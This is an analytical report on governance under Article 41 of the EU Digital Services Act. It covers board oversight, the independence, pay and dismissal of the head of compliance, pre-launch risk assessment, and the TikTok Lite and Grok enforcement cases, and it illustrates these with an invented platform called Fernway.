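The board can't consider every product change, since a large platform may make hundreds in a month, so it needs a written rule on which matters come to it. A sensible rule would cover any launch rated high-risk in the pre-launch risk assessment even after safeguards, any dispute that the head of compliance and a product executive cannot resolve, and any proposal to reject an auditor's recommendation. Executives can decide the rest within the approved strategy.

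### A year of board meetings

The reporting deadlines determine much of the board's calendar. Google sent regulators its risk assessment on 28 August 2024 and received its audit report on 27 September. It completed its implementation report on 27 October, the last day of the one-month period allowed, and published all three documents on 28 November. A board that met only in September and December could not have considered the auditor's recommendations before the response was due.

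The following calendar is for an invented video platform, Fernway Ireland Ltd., which has 60 million monthly users in the EU and an American parent company. Its board has five directors, two of whom have no operational role. Fernway must finish its yearly risk assessment by the end of August, and its audit report arrives in late September. The hours in the calendar cover only DSA business.

| Meeting | Papers | Decision in the minutes | Hours |
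|---|---|---|---|
| January, quarterly | Executives' risk strategy for the year; comments from the head of compliance | Approves the strategy after adding a limit on recommending strangers' accounts to minors | 2 |
| March, additional | Pre-launch risk assessment of a messaging feature; objection from the head of compliance | Allows the launch in the EU only with messages from strangers switched off for under-16s; asks for results by July | 1.5 |
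| April, quarterly | Compliance monitoring results; charter; register of conflicts | Renews the charter and ends one officer's part-time work in content moderation | 1.5 |
| July, quarterly | Draft yearly risk assessment; the compliance function's review of it; results of the messaging feature | Sends back the chapter on minors because it omits complaints data | 3 |
| August, additional | Corrected assessment; list of new safeguards with costs | Approves the safeguards and allows the assessment to go to regulators | 1 |
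| October, quarterly | Audit report; draft implementation report; staffing and budget requests | Adopts the implementation report, giving reasons for rejecting one recommendation; asks the parent for six more moderators | 2.5 |

The six meetings take 11.5 hours. A director who reads for two hours per hour of meeting would spend about 35 hours a year in total. The DSA sets no minimum, and the board of a provider with several services or a serious incident would need more time. A board that spends 20 minutes a quarter on the subject would struggle to show that it had read a risk assessment, let alone questioned it.

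Fernway's board considers resources in October because its parent is still setting the next year's budget. If it waited until January, it could only record that the money was insufficient. At each quarterly meeting, the two directors without operational roles also meet the head of compliance for a few minutes without the executives, so that the head can describe pressure from a colleague who would otherwise be in the room.

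### How boards fall short

In the first round of audits, 5% of conclusions on paragraph 2 were negative, which for 19 services means one. KPMG reports that auditors criticised some providers for having no formally established management body. Every company has directors, so the gap presumably arises when nobody has recorded that the board is the management body under the DSA, and the head of compliance reports to a group of managers with no standing in company law. A short resolution recording the board's role, adopted before the duties start, prevents this.

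Approval after the event is harder to spot because the file looks complete. If Fernway submits its risk assessment on 28 August and its board approves it on 15 September, the directors have approved a document they could no longer change. The same goes for a strategy approved in December for the year just ending. Anyone can check for this by comparing the date of the board's decision with the date the company acted on the document.

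Board minutes often record little more than who attended and which slides they saw. An entry such as "The board noted the update on systemic risks" shows only that the board received an update. A useful minute would record, for example, that the board considered launching with or without a safeguard, that the head of compliance advised against launching without it, and that the board followed the advice and accepted a six-week delay. By the second round of audits, many of KPMG's remaining criticisms concerned documents, including missing approvals from the head of compliance and poor evidence of the function's authority and reporting lines. Companies' lawyers sometimes prefer short minutes because a regulator may read them later, but under Article 41 short minutes may leave the provider unable to show that its board decided anything.

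The most serious failure is a local board that cannot stop a launch. Suppose the American engineers at Fernway's parent release the messaging feature worldwide, and the Irish directors hear of it the next morning. Their charter, strategy and minutes may all be in order, but they had no part in the decision that created the risk. To prevent this, the parent must agree in writing to get the board's approval before releasing in the EU any feature covered by the board's rule. The release system must be able to switch a feature off by country and require a record of that approval before switching it on. If the parent overrides the board anyway, the directors should record their objection and ask for the feature's withdrawal, because the provider remains liable for a decision its own board opposed.

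## Appointing the head of compliance and protecting the function's independence

Fernway's directors missed their chance to object to the messaging feature because nobody told them about it in time. The head of compliance was the obvious person to tell them. Whether the head can do that job depends on choices the provider makes before its duties start. The provider should define the role, assess the candidate, write the function's charter, fix pay and dismissal terms, staff the team and notify the regulators, roughly in that order. A provider that recruits before defining the role will tend to fit the role to the person it has found, such as a lawyer with two other jobs.

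### Defining the role

The head of compliance has "distinct responsibility" for the compliance function but can also hold other posts that leave enough time for the role and create no conflict of interest.

The DSA does not define "operational functions". The phrase is best read as covering any team that builds the service, runs it or earns money from it, such as engineering, advertising sales and content moderation. It should also include trust and safety teams. Their work protects users, but they write and enforce the platform's rules, and the compliance function has to judge how well they do it. The head of compliance should not write the yearly risk assessment, because the compliance function has to judge that too. At Google, the compliance function reviews the risk assessment independently and presents the results to the board and to the team that did the assessment.

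The head of compliance can remain independent while sitting in product meetings, seeing features before release and telling engineers that a safeguard is too weak. A head who avoided all of this would know too little to be useful.

Companies often add similar laws to the job. TikTok's advertisement for a *Head of Content Compliance, Europe* in Dublin combines the role of DSA compliance officer with monitoring under the Online Safety Act, the UK's law on harmful online content. Meta's advertisement for an *EU Content Regulatory Obligations Manager, European Content Integrity Compliance*, a post under the company's DSA compliance officer, covers the same two laws. Its advertisement for an *Integrity Compliance Specialist* adds EU rules on terrorist content and an Irish law on online safety and media. Combining these laws makes sense because they concern the same features and many of the same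 harms, but a British investigation could take up the head's time in the weeks when the EU risk assessment is due.

Meta appears to keep its other compliance roles separate. Meta (2026) names Andre Mintz as head of compliance for the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and says he has a dedicated function. Meta's *ODPO* describes a European office for data protection, and Meta's *Director & Associate General Counsel, Content & Compliance* describes lawyers who advise the content compliance function from outside it.

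One person could probably head compliance under both the DSA and the DMA, because the two laws describe the posts in nearly the same words. But the laws' aims can conflict. For example, the DMA may require a company to open its messaging service to rivals, while the head of DSA compliance worries that scammers will exploit the access. If one person holds both posts, they may resolve the conflict alone, and the board may never hear of it.

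### Which other jobs create a conflict

EU data protection law has dealt with combined roles for longer than the DSA has. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer to monitor and advise on how they handle personal data. The officer may hold another job if it creates no conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (C-453/21), decided in February 2023, the EU Court of Justice explained what counts as a conflict. The data protection officer of a German chipmaker also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The company removed the officer from the data protection role at the request of the regional data protection authority.

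The Court held that a conflict may exist if the other job involves deciding the objectives and methods of processing personal data. National courts must decide case by case, looking at the company's structure and internal rules. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled a few months later that the same person could not hold both posts.

Although *X-FAB Dresden* is not binding under the DSA, its reasoning carries over because people are poor judges of their own decisions. By analogy, a head of compliance should not decide what the service does or how it reduces a risk.

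This makes it awkward for a data protection officer to also be the head of compliance. Suppose the head concludes that Fernway needs to verify users' ages and presses for a particular method. Age checks involve processing personal data, perhaps identity documents or images of faces. If the head's view is decisive, the data protection officer has in effect chosen how the company processes that data, which *X-FAB Dresden* warns against.

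A head of compliance who designs mitigation measures has a similar problem even without holding a second post, because an officer who devised an age check cannot credibly report later that it works. In *Compliance Specialist/Senior Compliance Manager (Global Legal EMEA), Dublin*, TikTok describes the team as independently assuring compliance with the DSA, but also gives it the core role of working with product and other teams to "devise and lead on the implementation of compliance solutions", including ways of mitigating risk.

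In TikTok's defence, Article 41 makes compliance officers responsible for *ensuring* that effective measures are taken, and they would waste their expertise if they only criticised. Officers should set the requirements, while the product team should choose the technique, pay for it and be responsible for meeting the deadline. For example, an officer can insist that strangers must not be able to message children, in keeping with the strategy the board has approved, and can reject a proposal that fails to achieve this. If an officer does help with the design, another officer should test the result, or an outsider if the function has only one person.

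Reporting to the general counsel, the company's chief lawyer, raises another difficulty. TikTok places its head of content compliance in the Europe Legal Team, although that alone does not show who manages the head. Pinterest has advertised a US-based post, *Sr. Regulatory Compliance Lead*, whose holder runs the yearly DSA audit programme and reports to an assistant general counsel. That person is not the head of compliance, but a compliance officer has to oversee the work, because organising and supervising the provider's side of the audit is one of the compliance officers' tasks.

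Article 41 requires the head of compliance to report directly to the board, so a provider breaches it if the head can reach the board only through the general counsel. It is harder to judge an arrangement in which the head presents papers to the board but the general counsel approves the head's leave and expenses. In its favor, the general counsel does not run the service and has a standing in the company that few compliance officers have. But the general counsel also defends the company when the Commission investigates and may prefer that nobody write down an awkward finding, while the head has to cooperate with the Commission and needs the finding in writing.

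The general counsel can probably lawfully manage the head of compliance if the general counsel cannot edit the head's papers, set the head's pay or begin the head's dismissal. Making a non-executive director the head's manager would be simpler.

### Assessing the candidate

Article 41 requires officers to be qualified and experienced but does not specify a degree or a number of years. A regulator does not interview the candidate, although this can happen in banking. An advertisement for a head of compliance on the job board of GARP, an association of risk professionals, makes the appointment conditional on formal approval by the Central Bank of Ireland.

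According to the audit report published by X (2025), X's board assessed in writing whether the company's head of compliance was suitable. The assessment covered the personal qualities listed in Article 41 and also stature, which the law requires of the compliance function. Adding stature is useful because the function is unlikely to have much of it if its head has none.

TikTok required at least 15 years in compliance, five of them in a regulated business, and a professional qualification in law, finance, compliance, audit or a similar field. It listed understanding of platforms only as a preference. Such a candidate will know how to test controls and deal with regulators, and may be more used to disagreeing with management than someone who rose through a product team. Experience at a bank is less useful for judging whether a recommender system will lead a 13-year-old to videos about self-harm.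 If the head lacks the knowledge to judge this, the board should make sure a senior member of the team has it.

A suitability assessment should also cover conflicts that a CV does not show. A candidate from Fernway's own recommender team might know more than any outsider, but would start by reviewing features that former colleagues built and that the candidate may have designed. The board could appoint that person and assign those reviews to another officer for the first year. The board should repeat the assessment whenever the head of compliance takes on another role.

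According to its first audit report (X, 2024), X set up its compliance function in 2023, but the compliance officer in post at the end of the first audit year had arrived only in March 2024, more than six months after X's duties began. The auditor had limited information about the state of the function at the start of the period. A provider that cannot fill the post in time should appoint a qualified interim head and record the board's assessment of that person too.

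### Writing the charter

Article 41 does not mention a charter, but one is the usual place for the governance arrangements that paragraph 5 requires. X's auditors relied on documents setting out the function's responsibilities and reporting lines. A good charter also settles the arguments that will otherwise arise in the week before a launch. Fernway's could include the following terms:

- The officers can see the release schedule, the results of experiments and the underlying data, without asking the team concerned for permission.
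- Teams answer the officers' questions within five working days, and unanswered questions go to the board's next meeting.
- The head can put an item on the board's agenda, call an additional meeting and send papers that no executive has edited.
- Officers do no moderation, product or sales work, and they declare any earlier involvement in something they review.
- The function has its own budget, including money for outside lawyers and technical experts.

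The deadline for answers is needed because, even when an officer has a right of access, a busy team could otherwise delay answering until the feature is live. X's first auditor recorded numerous delays by business teams in answering the compliance function's requests, and was unsure whether the function had enough authority.

### Pay

Article 41 contains no rule on pay, but under the banking guidelines an officer is not independent if their pay depends on the activities they monitor. The board's duty to prevent conflicts of interest supports the same conclusion. Platforms disclose very little about how they pay compliance staff. Standard wording in Meta's job advert *Regulatory Engagement Lead* says that the listed pay excludes any bonus or shares, but this does not show that the person appointed would receive either.

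Senior technology staff are often paid partly in shares, so many providers will have to decide whether to give shares to the head of compliance. A bank can pay a compliance officer without reference to the trading desk's profits, but a platform's head of compliance monitors nearly the whole business, on which the share price depends. On a strict reading of the banking condition, the head should receive no shares.

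The strict reading may overstate the danger in a large group. Blocking one feature in the EU will rarely affect the share price of a company with several big products, though it might do so at a company that depends on a single service. Shares that the head cannot sell for years can encourage caution, since a later scandal would reduce their value.

The greater danger is that the head of compliance will forfeit shares by leaving before they vest. Suppose Fernway's head of compliance earns €200,000 a year and holds €300,000 in unvested shares. An executive who can threaten the head's job can then also threaten the loss of shares worth a year and a half's salary.

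The cleanest solution is to pay the head of compliance in cash, with non-executive directors setting the amount. If the company does use shares, they should be a small part of total pay, should not depend on growth or revenue targets, and should vest in full if the company removes the head for any reason other than serious fault on the head's part. Any bonus should depend on the quality of the function's work, and no executive whose products the head reviews should have a say in it.

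### Dismissal and the comparison with data protection officers

Under Article 41, the head of compliance cannot be removed without the management body's approval, but neither this provision nor the bank rule it draws on lists permitted grounds for removal. By the end of the first audit year, X's charter covered oversight of the compliance officer's termination, and the officer still reported to the chief executive.

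The GDPR takes a different approach. It limits the reasons for dismissing a data protection officer but does not require anyone's approval.

| Subject | Data protection officer | Head of compliance under Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | No minimum rank; reports directly to the highest management level | Senior manager; reports directly to the management body |
| Instructions | The organisation may not give instructions on how to perform the tasks | No express rule |
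| Dismissal | Unlawful if it is for performing the tasks | Lawful on any ground under the removal clause, with the management body's prior approval |
| Other penalties | Unlawful if they are for performing the tasks | No express rule |
| Contact details | The organisation publishes them and sends them to the regulator | The provider sends them to the regulators |

In *Leistritz* (C-534/20), decided in June 2022, the EU Court of Justice considered whether a country may protect data protection officers from dismissal more strictly than the GDPR does. Leistritz, a German company, had dismissed its officer, who also led its legal team, because it was restructuring and outsourcing both kinds of work. German law allows a company to dismiss an officer it is required to have only for "just cause", meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. The Court held that the GDPR permits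 such a rule, even for dismissals unconnected with the officer's tasks, provided that the rule does not undermine the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine those aims if it forced a company to keep an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the job properly. In *X-FAB Dresden*, the Court applied the same reasoning to removing someone from the post of data protection officer.

Suppose Fernway's board votes to remove its head of compliance and records the reason in the minutes as "repeated objections to the messaging feature". The GDPR would prohibit dismissing a data protection officer for a comparable reason, but the board has met the requirements of Article 41's removal clause. The Commission could still make a fairly strong argument that a head who can be removed for unwelcome advice is not independent, so the provider has breached paragraph 1 and the board has failed in its duty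 under paragraph 5. The provider could be fined on that basis, but Article 41 does not provide for the head to be reinstated.

Employment law gives the head of compliance only partial protection against dismissal. Irish law protects most employees against unfair dismissal once they have a year's service, and the usual remedy is compensation of up to two years' pay. A new head would normally lack that protection during the first risk assessment and most of the first audit. *Leistritz* suggests that a member state could require just cause for dismissing a head of compliance, since the Court treated protection against dismissal as a matter of social policy. A provider might object that the DSA does not allow extra national rules on the same subject.

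Providers can write better terms themselves. Fernway's contract with its head of compliance could limit removal to serious misconduct, long-term incapacity or a documented failure to do the job, and let the head address the board before it votes. It could also require the board's approval for a suspension, a demotion, a pay cut or a decision not to renew a fixed-term contract, because an executive can use any of these to push someone out. The board could still dismiss a head who does the job badly.

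### Staffing the team

KPMG observes that Article 41 has led platforms to hire compliance officers and that their second-line teams are growing, but gives no numbers. X's auditor treated a list of people and their titles as evidence that the board had allocated resources to managing systemic risks. The published version omits the details, so readers cannot tell how many people were listed.

Job advertisements give a better idea of how the work is divided. One post in Meta's function deals with regulators. The *Integrity Compliance Manager* covers risks and controls, and prepares escalation papers for the head of compliance and the Irish board. The *Integrity Compliance Lead* covers governance and reporting, including board papers, minutes and logs of decisions. The regulatory post required seven years' relevant experience and the other two asked for five. The Irish board receives quarterly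 updates, so Meta's DSA function reports to the provider's own board and not only to its parent's. TikTok's advertisement for a *Compliance Lead, eCommerce* describes a second-line team for online shopping whose leader reports to the European head of content and safety compliance.

A provider can estimate how many compliance officers it needs by adding up the days their work will take. Fernway might expect 40 product changes a year that need a full review, at three days each, and 60 obligations to test, at four days each. It might add 150 days for the audit, 150 for regulators' questions, 80 for reviewing the risk assessment and 40 for training staff. The total is 780 days, so at 200 working days per person, Fernway needs about four officers besides the head. The board can correct the estimates after a year if they prove wrong, and it will know which work would stop if it cut a post.

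Article 41 does not specify where compliance officers must work. Meta and TikTok recruit them mainly in Dublin, close to their Irish regulator, and TikTok also uses London. If the engineers are in California, a team based only in Dublin may hear of changes late because of the eight-hour time difference. Fernway could place one officer with the engineers and have the head of compliance in Dublin decide that officer's pay and appraisal.

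### Notifying the regulators

Article 41 sets no separate deadline for sending the head's details to the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, so the safest date is the day the duties start. X's auditor checked that the company had sent the details to both. The notice should come from the company secretary or someone else who will remain if the head leaves.

The provider should send regulators a new notice whenever the head changes. Regulators will then know that someone has left, but not why. If the provider voluntarily shares the board's reasons, they will have some of the information a bank's supervisor gets. Publishing the head's name is optional, though Meta was already naming its DMA head publicly in 2024. A public name gives researchers and worried employees someone to contact, but it can also expose that person to harassment, particularly on a platform with bitter disputes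 over moderation. Publishing a contact address for the function may be a better choice.

### The same duty for a nonprofit

The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, has the same duties under Article 41 as Meta. Rogers, one of the foundation's lawyers, argues in *Wikipedia and the Digital Services Act* that the DSA probably takes up a larger share of resources at the foundation than at any other very large platform. The foundation relies on donations, and volunteers write the articles and set the editorial policies. Wikipedia carries no advertising and does not use algorithms to promote content.

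The foundation takes in somewhat under $200 million a year, while Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion. A $1 million compliance team would take at least 0.5% of the foundation's revenue and less than 0.001% of Meta's.

Reach is only part of risk. The usual reply, that risk follows reach, is a good reason to keep Wikipedia covered by the law, since a false claim about an election can mislead millions of readers whether or not the website makes a profit. But a service that shows everyone the same page cannot push a vulnerable teenager towards ever more extreme material in the way a personalised feed can.

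Article 41 allows for some of this difference, because "sufficient" resources depend on how much there is to monitor. The foundation has no advertising or recommender system, so it has fewer duties to check and can justify a smaller team. But it still has the fixed costs of a separate senior head, a yearly audit and a board that reviews its risk strategies. Other parts of the DSA do take a provider's finances into account, capping the yearly supervisory fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income and tying maximum fines to turnover.

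*Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wikipedia passed its first audit, by the firm Holistic AI, with some non-material failings. According to KPMG (2025), it was the only one of the 19 services audited in that round to receive no negative conclusion. This suggests that a nonprofit can meet the duty, though Rogers's complaint is about the cost of doing so. It does not prove that Wikipedia complied better than the other services, because different auditors used different methods.

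Exempting nonprofits from Article 41 would remove the person best placed to warn the board and do little to reduce the cost of the audit. Rogers makes the more modest proposal that countries align their risk assessments, so that the foundation need not repeat nearly the same exercise for each one. That would save money without weakening the head of compliance. Legislators could also allow a longer gap between audits for a service with a clean record and no personalised feed.

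## Getting risks assessed before a product is launched

The hardest of the compliance officers' six tasks is in Article 41(3)(b), which requires them to ensure that the provider identifies its systemic risks and takes effective measures against them. This is hard because other people build the service and choose its safeguards. Officers who do that work themselves to get a good result become responsible for the risks they should be checking, but if they keep their distance, they may not learn about a dangerous feature until the press reports it.

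### What the officers have to ensure

On a strict reading, the officers have failed in their duty if the assessment misses a serious risk or a safeguard doesn't work, even if they warned everyone. A recent case about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram gives this reading some support. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four yearly assessments. Meta can still contest the finding. If it stands, an officer who only had to point out the problem could have met the duty in all four assessments, and legislators can hardly have intended that.

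On the narrower reading, which the bank rule supports, officers test other people's work and escalate problems they cannot get fixed. This suits a second-line team better, because an officer who is blamed for every missed risk will want to write the assessment and choose the safeguards. The product team then has less reason to be careful, since if something goes wrong it can say that compliance approved the launch.

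The narrower reading is the better one, provided that the officers can hold up a launch. Otherwise, a feature may be live before anyone has read their objections. A hold delays the launch until the assessment is complete and an executive or the board has answered the officers' objections. The decision stays with the people who run the business, whereas a veto would give it to the head of compliance, who would then share responsibility for the consequences. Article 41 gives officers neither power, but a provider can write a hold into its own launch rules.

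Holds delay launches, and an anxious officer could use them too freely. At Fernway, the invented video platform, a hold therefore lasts at most ten working days. By then the head of compliance must lift it or take the dispute to the board.

### The yearly assessment, step by step

Article 34 sets out what the yearly assessment must cover, but not how to organise it or when the compliance officers should join. At a minimum, the officers should review the finished draft, as Google's compliance function does. But a reviewer who sees only the draft will struggle to notice what it omits, so the officers should be involved from the start.

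The Digital Services Act requires the assessment to cover the service and "its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The assessment must consider how recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and the provider's use of data influence each risk. It must also account for deliberate manipulation and for differences between countries and languages.

Platforms have still left out important features. According to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), X has produced three yearly reports without assessing Grok, the AI chatbot built into its platform. Snap devoted seven pages of its first assessment to physical and mental well-being but concentrated on harmful content. *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (Knight Georgetown Institute, 2025) criticises it for ignoring Snapchat's design, including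 a map of users' locations and a feature that recommended adults to minors as contacts. Officers can catch such gaps by listing features themselves from the company's release records and asking for a written reason for each one missing from the draft scope.

The next step is to establish what the company already knows. A compliance officer should not learn about the company's own research from a lawsuit. Lawsuits in the United States have brought out internal documents from several platforms, and the Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares those from Snap and YouTube with the companies' EU risk assessments for 2025. Snap's chief executive testified that the company employed no "full-time mental health researchers". Plaintiffs look for damaging material, so court records may make a company look worse than its complete files would.

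Officers should ask the research teams for every study that bears on a risk, including unfinished studies and those with unwelcome findings, and record which ones the assessment uses. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to regulators on request, so it may later have difficulty explaining why a study is missing.

Providers must take the severity and probability of each risk into account, but the DSA gives no formula for scoring it. Recital 79 suggests considering how many people a harm could affect and how hard it would be to reverse. According to ECNL (2026), a group that works on civil society law, X calls inherent risk (the risk before safeguards) "a function of probability and severity". TikTok rated its residual risk to fundamental rights (the risk after safeguards) as "Medium" in its third year. ECNL objects that TikTok gives no substantive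 information about the underlying assessment. Without that information, outsiders cannot check the rating, and neither could a compliance officer who was given only the rating.

Suppose Fernway rates severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A catastrophic but rare harm would score 5 (5 × 1), the same as a trivial annoyance that happens all the time (1 × 5). The officers should therefore insist that the most severe harms, such as the sexual abuse of children, never count as low risk, whatever their score. Vergnolle notes that X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" in one report because it had assessed its controls as "managed".

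The step from inherent to residual risk needs the closest checking, because an optimistic team can make a large risk look small by listing safeguards that few people use. Snap refers to Family Center, its tool for parents, more than 40 times in its risk assessment. Litigation documents indicate that only 0.33% of teenage users were enrolled in it, according to a press release from the Knight Georgetown Institute. If 10,000 teenagers a year would receive harmful messages without the tool, and enrolled teenagers face the same risk as others, then even perfect protection would spare only 33 of the 10,000, too few to justify lowering a probability score.

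The Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* argues that the DSA does not define these three requirements for mitigation measures well enough, and that platforms may respond with overly broad measures that restrict free expression. The board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, proposes borrowing the test that international human rights law applies to limits on expression. A measure would have to be based on a clear rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

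Officers should therefore object to excessive measures as well as weak ones. Fernway could stop strangers from messaging teenagers by removing messaging for everyone under 18, but this would also cut teenagers off from friends and support groups. Blocking only strangers' messages to under-16s would restrict teenagers much less. To find out whether that is effective, the product team has to predict a result before the launch, such as half as many reports of unwanted contact by July. The officers then have to compare the prediction with the July figures.

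The executive in charge of the product signs a statement confirming that the assessment is complete and accepting the remaining risk. The head of compliance signs a separate statement on whether the assessment and the safeguards are adequate, with reasons. Both statements go to the board. A single box marked "approved by compliance" would blur the executive's and the compliance head's responsibilities.

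The provider must send the results of its risk assessment to the Commission and its national regulator without undue delay, but need not publish them until three months after it receives the audit report. Regulators can therefore act on a weak assessment long before the public can read it. The Commission received X's first report on 14 September 2023 and relied on it, among other things, to open an investigation that December. X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025).

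Under Recital 85, successive assessments should build on each other and show how the risks have changed. *From First to Second Iteration*, an analysis by the civil society groups Liberties and EPD, finds no substantive change on elections and public debate in the second set of published reports. Before a report goes out, the compliance officers should compare it with the previous year's and ask the product teams to explain any serious risk whose score and safeguards have both stayed the same.

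### When a launch needs its own assessment

A yearly assessment can't deal with a feature launched a month later, so Article 34 also requires an assessment before providers launch "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on systemic risks. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) says this clause "turns a product launch into a regulatory event". But the DSA does not define "critical impact" or specify who at the provider decides whether a feature will have one.

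Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that in the first year of audits, KPMG at AliExpress, Deloitte at Booking.com and EY at Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an extra risk assessment. None of them named a feature that should have been assessed, which would have meant proposing a threshold themselves. Albert objects that this leaves platforms largely free to set the standards by which others will judge them. That seems right, though an auditor who proposed a threshold in the first year would have had little to base it on.

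Other terms in the clause also need interpreting. "Deploying" has no minimum number of users or countries, so a trial in one country can count. A change in how a recommender system ranks videos can do as much harm as a new button, although "functionalities" suggests visible features. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a harmful "rabbit hole" effect of the recommender system. The impact must be on "the risks identified pursuant to this Article", which is best read as every kind of risk in Article 34. A lawyer could argue that the phrase excludes risks the provider had never identified, but then a provider with a poor yearly assessment would have fewer duties than one with a good assessment.

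The compliance function is better placed than the product team to decide whether a launch is critical. The product team knows the feature best, but it wants to launch, and answering "yes" could delay the launch by several weeks. Classifying a launch means deciding whether a legal duty applies, and a compliance officer can do that without designing anything or taking over responsibility for the risk. Officers cannot classify a launch they haven't heard about, so the product team has to tell them early.

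### A gate in the launch process

Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme on children's safety online, describes how Snap reviews new features for safety and privacy. Such reviews are useful, but they don't by themselves give an independent officer a say. The process also needs a checkpoint that no feature can pass without a record from the compliance function.

At Fernway, every team fills in a short form when it starts designing a change, and the release system will not ship the change in the EU without it. The form includes these questions:

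- Does the change reward people for spending time on the service or inviting others?
- Can people use it to make or alter images of real people?
- Does it give strangers a new way to contact minors?
- Does it change what the recommender system tries to maximise?
- Does it remove or weaken a safeguard on which the last risk assessment relied?

A form with a "yes" answer goes to the compliance officers, who decide within two working days what the change needs. If they call for a pre-launch assessment, the product team writes it, using the same scoring as the yearly assessment. The officers review it and either record that they have no objection or place a hold. Fernway sends the completed assessment to the Commission and the Irish regulator before the release, because the duty to send results without undue delay covers every assessment under Article 34. The feature does not need approval from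 either regulator.

Suppose Fernway makes 3,600 changes a year. The form might send 200 of them to the officers, who give 40 a full review and ask for a pre-launch assessment of six. If only the messaging feature is still high-risk after safeguards, only that feature must go to the board. The officers also spot-check some forms with no "yes" answers, because a team in a hurry can answer "no" to everything.

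Two of the questions come from the cases of TikTok Lite and Grok, but a list built from past scandals will miss new kinds of feature. Fernway therefore adds a general question about whether the change would raise any score in the yearly assessment by a full level. This gives "critical impact" a working definition, though it depends on honest scoring. A team that believes its controls on child abuse material are "managed" may decide that an image generator changes nothing, so the specific questions have to stay on the form as well.

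### TikTok Lite's rewards programme

TikTok Lite is a slimmed-down version of the TikTok app. In April 2024 TikTok launched it in France and Spain with a programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, according to EUbusiness' *Tiktok accedes to EU demand to withdraw Lite Rewards*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* reports that TikTok had not assessed the programme's risks or sent the Commission a report before the launch.

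The Commission opened formal proceedings on 22 April. Table.Media's *DSA* (2024) reports that TikTok, which faced a deadline, submitted a risk assessment the next day. TikTok soon suspended the programme voluntarily. On 5 August the Commission made two commitments by TikTok legally binding and closed the case. They require TikTok to keep the programme out of the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

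Any account of what a working compliance function would have done is inference, but its first step seems clear. Officers who saw the design before April would have asked for a risk assessment and held the launch in both countries until it was complete. TikTok had been under the DSA's top tier of duties since August 2023, and a programme that pays people to watch more videos plainly bears on the risks to minors and to people's well-being. After the assessment, TikTok might have changed the programme or dropped it. Even if it had launched the programme unchanged, it would have had an assessment to show the Commission.

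By 22 April it was too late to get the risks assessed before launch. The head of compliance could still have asked the board to suspend the programme at once and made sure that the assessment stated plainly when TikTok had written it. TikTok submitted the assessment a day after proceedings opened. It might have existed in draft for weeks, or a team might have put it together in a few days, but the Commission received it when people were already collecting points.

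The officers' work would have continued after August, because any breach of the commitments would immediately count as a breach of the DSA. Somebody has to compare each new rewards scheme with the withdrawn one, including schemes from teams that don't know about TikTok Lite. The settlement also left the legal meaning of "critical impact" open, because the Commission closed the case without ruling on it.

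### Grok on X

The investigation of Grok could fill that gap. Since 2024, X has added Grok features to its platform that let users generate text and images and get context on posts, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, users could also have Grok alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress the people pictured, including children. Vergnolle puts the number of images of child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

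On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened its investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being. It is also checking whether X assessed the risks before launch and sent it that assessment, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). Also on 26 January, the Commission extended a separate investigation of X's recommender systems, which dates from December 2023. The Grok case was still open on 3 December 2026.

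X's best defence may be that Grok is a separate product. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X, found three variants of Grok, and concluded that Grok is either part of X's own service or a related system, which would mean it belonged in X's risk assessment. The argument is strong for a chatbot that answers inside X and posts its images there, but weaker for a standalone app. The Commission has largely avoided this problem by investigating only Grok's functions within X.

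The right-hand column of this table is inference throughout.

| Date | What happened | What a working compliance function would probably have done |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | X starts adding Grok's functions | Asked for a pre-launch assessment of image generation and held the EU release until X had finished it and sent it to the Commission |
| Yearly assessments after Grok's arrival | X does not assess Grok | Compared the scope with X's release records and taken the omission to the board |
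| Late 2025 | Users can have Grok alter photographs of real people | Treated this as a new launch and held it until tests showed that Grok refused to undress people |
| Early 2026 | Sexualised images spread on X | Called for X to switch image editing off in the EU immediately, and for an additional board meeting |
| 26 January 2026 | The Commission opens its investigation | Preserved the documents, dealt with the Commission's questions and had the missing assessment written |

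Grok's omission from X's yearly risk assessments is the easiest failure to judge. Leaving it out of the first report, in September 2023, was reasonable because Grok had not yet launched. By the next report, X had a new image generator on a platform with tens of millions of EU users, and its auditor was criticising its risk assessments. Those facts gave a compliance officer enough reason to ask why Grok was missing.

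It is less certain that anyone would have listened. For at least part of 2024, X's compliance officer reported to the chief executive, so an objection might have stopped there. Vergnolle also cites press reports that Grok's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, a year in which the chatbot reached an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. If those figures are right, delaying the launch would have achieved little unless X also hired people to fix the problems the assessment found.

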